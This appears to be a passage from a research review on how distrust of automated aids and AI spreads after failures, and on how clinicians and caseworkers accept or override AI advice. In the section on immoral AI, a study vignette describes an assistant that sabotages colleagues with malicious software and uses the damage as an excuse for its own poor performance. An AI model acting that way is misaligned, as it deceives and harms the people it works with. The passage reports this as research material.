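Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, because an aircraft or a factory may have several automated aids that work independently. An operator who sees one aid fail may lose trust only in that aid (*component-specific trust*) or in the others too (*system-wide trust*).

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe conflicting results. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in that subsystem could change without affecting trust in the other two. But when Keller and Rice had people monitor aircraft gauges with two aids, one perfectly reliable and one unreliable, trust in the reliable aid fell too, although by less. In a follow-up with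 more aids, people treated the aids as a unit almost regardless of how much information and feedback they received.

Studies of drones found the same thing. Feedback on each drone's performance stopped people from trusting all the drones equally, but one unreliable drone still lowered trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes didn't prevent this either.

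Experience may explain the difference. Lee and Moray's participants used the plant over several days, while people in most of the later studies had about an hour or less. The later studies also tended to impose time limits, a difficult task or a second simultaneous task. Judging each aid separately takes attention, so a busy operator may form a single impression of them all. In one flight simulation, system-wide trust made people perform worse with all of the aids, including the reliable ones. But in a factory that is safe only when every subsystem works, stopping everything after one failure may be the right response.

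Lopez and colleagues tried to separate the components by giving them different voices. In their experiment, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant, with its own voice, for each room. At first the automation never failed. Then its reliability dropped to 60% in the living room but stayed perfect in the other rooms. Participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 before and after the change.

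| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged people to judge each component separately when deciding how much to trust it, and that a single voice encouraged them to judge the system as a whole. But with one voice, trust in the working rooms rose, so distrust didn't spread in either group. The failing room may have made the others look better by comparison. People may also have learned that the other rooms never failed, but that wouldn't explain why trust in those rooms rose only in the group with one voice.

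The voices had no significant effect on what people did. Overall, participants automated the living room less often and the other rooms more often, which was the right response to the failures. They could locate the problem unusually easily, because after each failure a voice told them which room's lights it had not adjusted correctly. A nurse who finds one wrong dose gets no such explanation, and has to work out whether the program is unreliable for kidney patients, for blood thinners or in general.

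Distrust can also spread from machines to people. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, asked 392 people in the United States and India to imagine that the automatic system for releasing oxygen masks had failed on a commercial flight. Participants lost trust in other, independent devices on the aircraft and in the crew, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive.

Some of this distrust makes sense, because the same company maintains all the devices. A broken mask system may be a sign of careless maintenance, for which the manager and the chief executive are responsible. It is harder to see why the failure should make people trust the flight attendants less. Mehta and Rice found that emotion accounted for part of the effect, which suggests that people weren't only reasoning about shared causes.

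Distrust after a failure doesn't always spread between people and machines. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, compared a medical scan with academic advice. A human expert's mistake lowered trust in the expert but did not significantly change ratings of the AI the expert worked with, or of the two as a team.

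### From one AI to another

In the widest kind of spillover, one AI's failure makes people distrust other AIs they have never used. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this, with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about the state of Arkansas cutting the home care of a woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would miscalculate benefits in Kentucky.

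People thought the second algorithm was more likely to fail than the second person. Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference*. It differs from algorithm aversion, in which people avoid the same algorithm they saw make a mistake. The table gives people's average ratings of how likely an error was in several of the experiments, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

| Experiment | Another algorithm | Another person |
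|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Benefit fraud, judged by people who work or trained in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, after reading that states' systems differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, second experiment | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, with a person making the final decision | 4.30 | not applicable |

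The researchers think this happens because people see algorithms as similar to one another. In another experiment, participants rated how similar algorithms are at 5.60 out of 7, and how similar people doing the same job are at 4.46. Knowing more about AI did not significantly reduce the effect.

The comparison has a weakness, because every group read about a failure. People who already thought algorithms were bad at calculating benefits might have given a high rating without reading the story. But in the experiment on differences between states, participants who read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common, expected significantly less error from the second algorithm. So at least part of the original rating seems to have come from the belief that the two algorithms were alike.

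This is also how people should respond, since learning that two systems are unrelated reduces *s*. Longoni and colleagues point out that government systems are unlikely to be alike, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own. The participants who weren't told this may have reasoned well from a wrong assumption. The results also may not apply to a program that makes an occasional mistake, because in several of the experiments a review had found that most of the algorithm's calculations were wrong.

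The spread of distrust varied with people's general attitudes to technology. In one experiment, people first rated their discomfort with new technology from 1 to 5. Only those who scored above about 3.2, slightly below the average, expected significantly more error from a second algorithm than from a second person. General distrust may therefore contribute to spillover as well as result from it, although the researchers only measured discomfort and did not change it. For example, a nurse who already dislikes new technology might take one bad dose recommendation as confirmation of her view of all such programs, while a colleague might see a problem with only that program.

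Longoni and colleagues also found that parents and pregnant women who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for family benefits in their own state than those who had read about a person's failure. The gap was about 1 point on a 7-point scale. Only about 30% of this gap seemed to come from expecting the state's algorithm to make mistakes. The rest may reflect other objections, such as not wanting a machine to decide whether a family gets help. Participants only stated their intentions, and a family short of money might apply anyway.

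Some evidence is closer to actual use. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes a "one bad apple" effect among people who worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, they became less willing to use unrelated ones.

### When an AI does something immoral

An AI can also lose people's good opinion by behaving badly rather than making a mistake. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had people read about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant disrupted its colleagues' work by downloading malicious software so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

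In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to behave immorally, for example by breaking the law. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

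| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After immoral behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

When one assistant behaved badly, people thought worse of similar assistants, and this effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans. In the second experiment, only the AI's behaviour affected opinions of its group as a whole, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard. That experiment changed several things at once, including the name and the size of the group, so it can't show which change stopped the human's behaviour from affecting opinions of other humans.

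The result is weaker evidence of unfairness than the phrase "double standard" suggests. Even after reading about the sabotage, people thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally. They also had far more experience with humans than with AIs, so they would learn almost nothing about humanity from one more dishonest human assistant, but might have little other evidence about how AIs behave. Manoli and colleagues offer this lack of experience with AIs as one possible explanation for the result, along with the belief that AIs are all alike.

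Manoli and colleagues asked about AI's moral character, but not whether participants would trust an AI's answers or act on them. A low opinion of AI's character may not make people reject its advice. In Michel and Siegrist's Swiss survey, distrust of AI's intentions was not significantly related to how much of a task people wanted AI to do. A nurse could decide that AIs are capable of sabotage and still accept a dose recommended by a program that has been right on every shift she has worked.

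## Records of AI advice accepted and overridden at work

Most people in the experiments knew that nobody would be harmed if they followed bad advice. Records of real decisions don't have this problem, but they are scarce. Only 2 of the 45 medical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, searched more widely and found 140 studies. Of these, 57 measured trust, mostly by asking people about it. Relatively few of the 140 looked at what happened to patients.

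Existing records show how people responded to particular recommendations, but not what they thought of AI in general. The records are therefore mainly evidence about case-specific doubt.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each case from 1 to 20. It uses government records on the family to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the program labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval.

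The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the program had calculated some scores from incorrect information. It would be unethical to show hotline workers false scores on purpose, but this fault had done so by accident. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the scores workers saw. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

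| What the worker saw | Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Label was a mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. The first figure includes the mistaken labels, so the gap in override rates between correct and mistaken labels is wider than 9 percentage points. Even so, workers accepted more than half of the mistaken labels.

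The workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated those with underestimated scores about twice as often as the others. The results of the investigations suggest that they were right, since more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

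Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these cases about as often as correctly scored ones. This may be because a worker looking through a family's records can easily notice something alarming that the program missed, but may not notice that there is less to worry about than the score implies.

These results don't prove that workers distrusted the wrong scores. Workers who never looked at the score would also investigate high-risk families more often than low-risk ones, and so would seem to be correcting the program's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked whether the program had changed workers' decisions. The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it adopted the program, but the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among cases that deserved a mandatory label, while workers investigated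 fewer low-risk cases.

However, among the cases that deserved a mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was correct or far too low. If the scores had caused the increase from 58% to 71%, workers should have investigated fewer of the cases with low displayed scores. The program's arrival may have encouraged them to study the county's records more carefully, whatever score they saw, but the data can't show whether it did.

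De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers noticed the program's mistakes partly because they could still see the original records, which were correct, and had learned to screen calls before the program existed. New employees who have always had a score might notice mistakes less often. The study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the program should have calculated. The program could still misjudge a family from correct information, and the study doesn't show how well workers would notice that.

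### Sepsis alerts that clinicians confirmed or dismissed

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) searches hospital records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each alert prompts a clinician to record whether the patient has sepsis, which gives the hospital a log of the answers. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system produced 31,591 alerts at five American hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. With most systems of this kind, clinicians respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

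Most of the alerts were false alarms, so a confirmation rate of 38% is not necessarily a sign of distrust. Clinicians were quite selective about which alerts they accepted. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who, according to a later analysis of patient records, had sepsis. The figures imply that they confirmed about 25% for the other patients.

The difference may exaggerate how good their judgement was. The later analysis counted patients as having sepsis partly because clinicians had ordered tests or treatment for a suspected infection. A doctor who believes an alert is more likely to order these, so the patient is more likely to be counted as having sepsis and the doctor is more likely to appear right. This problem is common in records from real work, because a decision can affect the evidence used to judge it.

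Different things seem to have influenced whether clinicians answered an alert and whether they agreed with it. Emergency staff and clinicians who had recently used the system were more likely to answer promptly. The patient's symptoms made little difference to how promptly clinicians answered, but clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked typical signs of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. They also dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night, even after the analysis allowed for differences between patients. This may be due to workload, which is unrelated to whether an alert is believable.

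Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals. All of them had used TREWS for at least six months, whereas many of the clinicians in the interviews described earlier had only imagined using AI. The doctors said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with TREWS. Several clinicians mentioned things they could observe at the bedside but the program could not.

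These users had case-specific doubts about a system they otherwise thought well of. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it, and learning how researchers had tested it. None fully understood how it worked, and they didn't think knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions.

The clinicians did want to be able to check an alert against the patient's condition. Henry and colleagues warn that clinicians may reject a correct prediction if it comes before any symptoms they can verify. At this hospital, TREWS issued an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. That probably made its alerts more acceptable, but it also gave clinicians less warning. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested clinical trial evidence, or the experience of dismissing an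 alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

The interviews may give too favourable a picture, because some of the researchers had helped develop TREWS and the hospital had been unusually successful in using it. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used competitor, did much worse. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and produced many false alarms, and that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023.

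That figure reflects workload and alert fatigue (people stop responding when they get too many alerts) as much as the model's failures. Staff may never have read the other 87%, so the figure doesn't show that they judged them wrong. People who routinely ignore a system's alerts, for whatever reason, behave as if they distrusted the whole system, and they miss its correct warnings along with its false alarms.

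### Advice that experts checked afterwards

Few workplace studies record whether each piece of advice was right. Some of the best recent evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs but are not doctors. Since 2024 these officers have used AI Consult, a program that comments on their notes using an OpenAI language model.

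In the first version of the AI tool, staff had to press a button to get advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that the share of visits in which staff did so rose from 4% to 47% in eight months. Staff rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up.

They acted on the advice much less often than these ratings suggest. For Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which staff had asked for the longest form of advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The panel also judged the advice itself:

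- In 115 visits the AI recommended something potentially harmful, and clinicians followed at least part of it in 67 of them (58%). Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result.
- Clinicians reduced a risk in their original plan by following the AI's advice in 118 visits. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that this was 22% of the visits in which the advice could have helped.

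The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice to good. Clinicians had to change their plan to follow helpful advice, but harmful advice sometimes endorsed a mistake already in the plan, so they could "follow" it by doing nothing. The researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions of this kind. Much of the gap could therefore come from clinicians sticking to their first decision. Jackson and colleagues mention the same tendency in other real deployments, where clinicians rejected AI advice that conflicted with their initial judgement.

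Clinicians sometimes adopted a new mistake from the AI, which in one case led to an unnecessary antibiotic prescription. They may also have ignored good advice because of earlier bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues report that staff lost confidence in the program when its answers didn't suit local conditions, for example when it suggested drugs the clinics didn't stock. This would be a form of spillover, but Obong’o and colleagues found that confidence in the program generally grew over time.

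The second version of AI Consult checks the notes automatically and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but can leave their decision unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to this version. For the others, the program ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have issued without displaying them.

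Penda tracked how many visits clinicians "left in red", meaning that the program's last check still flagged a serious problem. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians might have missed the alerts, seen them but not read them, or read them and decided not to act.

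Managers then coached the clinicians and told them how their override rates compared with their colleagues'. The rates fell substantially, which suggests that many of the earlier overrides were not firm judgements that the AI was wrong. Some clinicians, for instance, had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late.

Independent doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the program found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The left-in-red rate is a less reliable measure of good decisions because it measures whether clinicians resolved the AI's alerts, not whether the alerts were right. Clinicians who want a better rate than their colleagues have a reason to accept wrong alerts as well as right ones.

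A later randomised trial at the same clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), did check whether the alerts were right. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in about 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in about 4%.

| What the clinician did with the alert | Number of alerts |
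|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |

The experts considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. At most 232 of those were rejections of the advice, and at most 195 were decisions to follow it fully, though it is unlikely that all 195 were unjustified. In the other unjustified decisions, at least 289, the clinician followed only part of the advice. Partial acceptance was therefore the most common kind of unjustified decision, and it would not be visible in a log that recorded advice only as "accepted" or "overridden".

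The program did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians' uneven use of its advice may have weakened any effect. But treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in each group, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

### What an override can reveal

Hospitals often know how many recommendations their staff override but not how many of those recommendations were wrong. Suppose that on each of two wards, a dosing program makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them are wrong, and the nurses override 30.

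| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses overridden | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right doses overridden | 12 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| All overrides | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Wrong doses accepted | 2 | 14 |

The nurses on ward A catch nearly all the wrong doses the program recommends. Those on ward B override 30% of the wrong doses and 30% of the right ones, which is no better than overriding 30% of all doses at random. A manager who saw only the override rates would think the two wards used the program equally well.

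General distrust could explain Ward B's record, but so could other things. For example, the nurses might trust the program but be too busy on some shifts to read its recommendations. A manager could check this by comparing override rates on quiet and busy shifts. If the nurses override far more doses when they are busy, whichever patients they are treating, reducing their workload may help more than improving the program.

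Ward A's record is also ambiguous. Its nurses may be good at noticing suspicious recommendations, or they may work out every dose themselves, like a hotline worker who never looks at the score. The hospital could investigate this using shadow mode, hiding the recommendations from some of the nurses and checking how often their doses differed from the program's. If they differed as often as on the rest of the ward, and for the same kinds of patients, the program was probably having little influence.

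People can also override advice they believe. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that hotline workers may trust the program to predict one kind of risk but decide against an investigation for another reason, such as a recent visit to the same family. At Penda, an early design gave advice only when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back.

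Some overrides reflect the decision-maker's own leanings. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of American bail hearings in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had made some recommended sentences too short or too long. Judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences but to discount mistakenly harsh ones. Those recommendations didn't come from AI, but the pattern shows that people can reject one kind of mistake because they dislike its result, without being better at recognising mistakes in general.

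Fear of blame can raise or lower the number of recorded overrides. It can make clinicians reject even good advice, as the interviews in Jordan suggested. But it can also make a nurse accept a dose she doubts, if overriding it would mean justifying herself to a manager. Allegheny County's workers were in a similar position, since they needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label. They may have doubted some of the mistaken labels they accepted but not thought them worth an argument.
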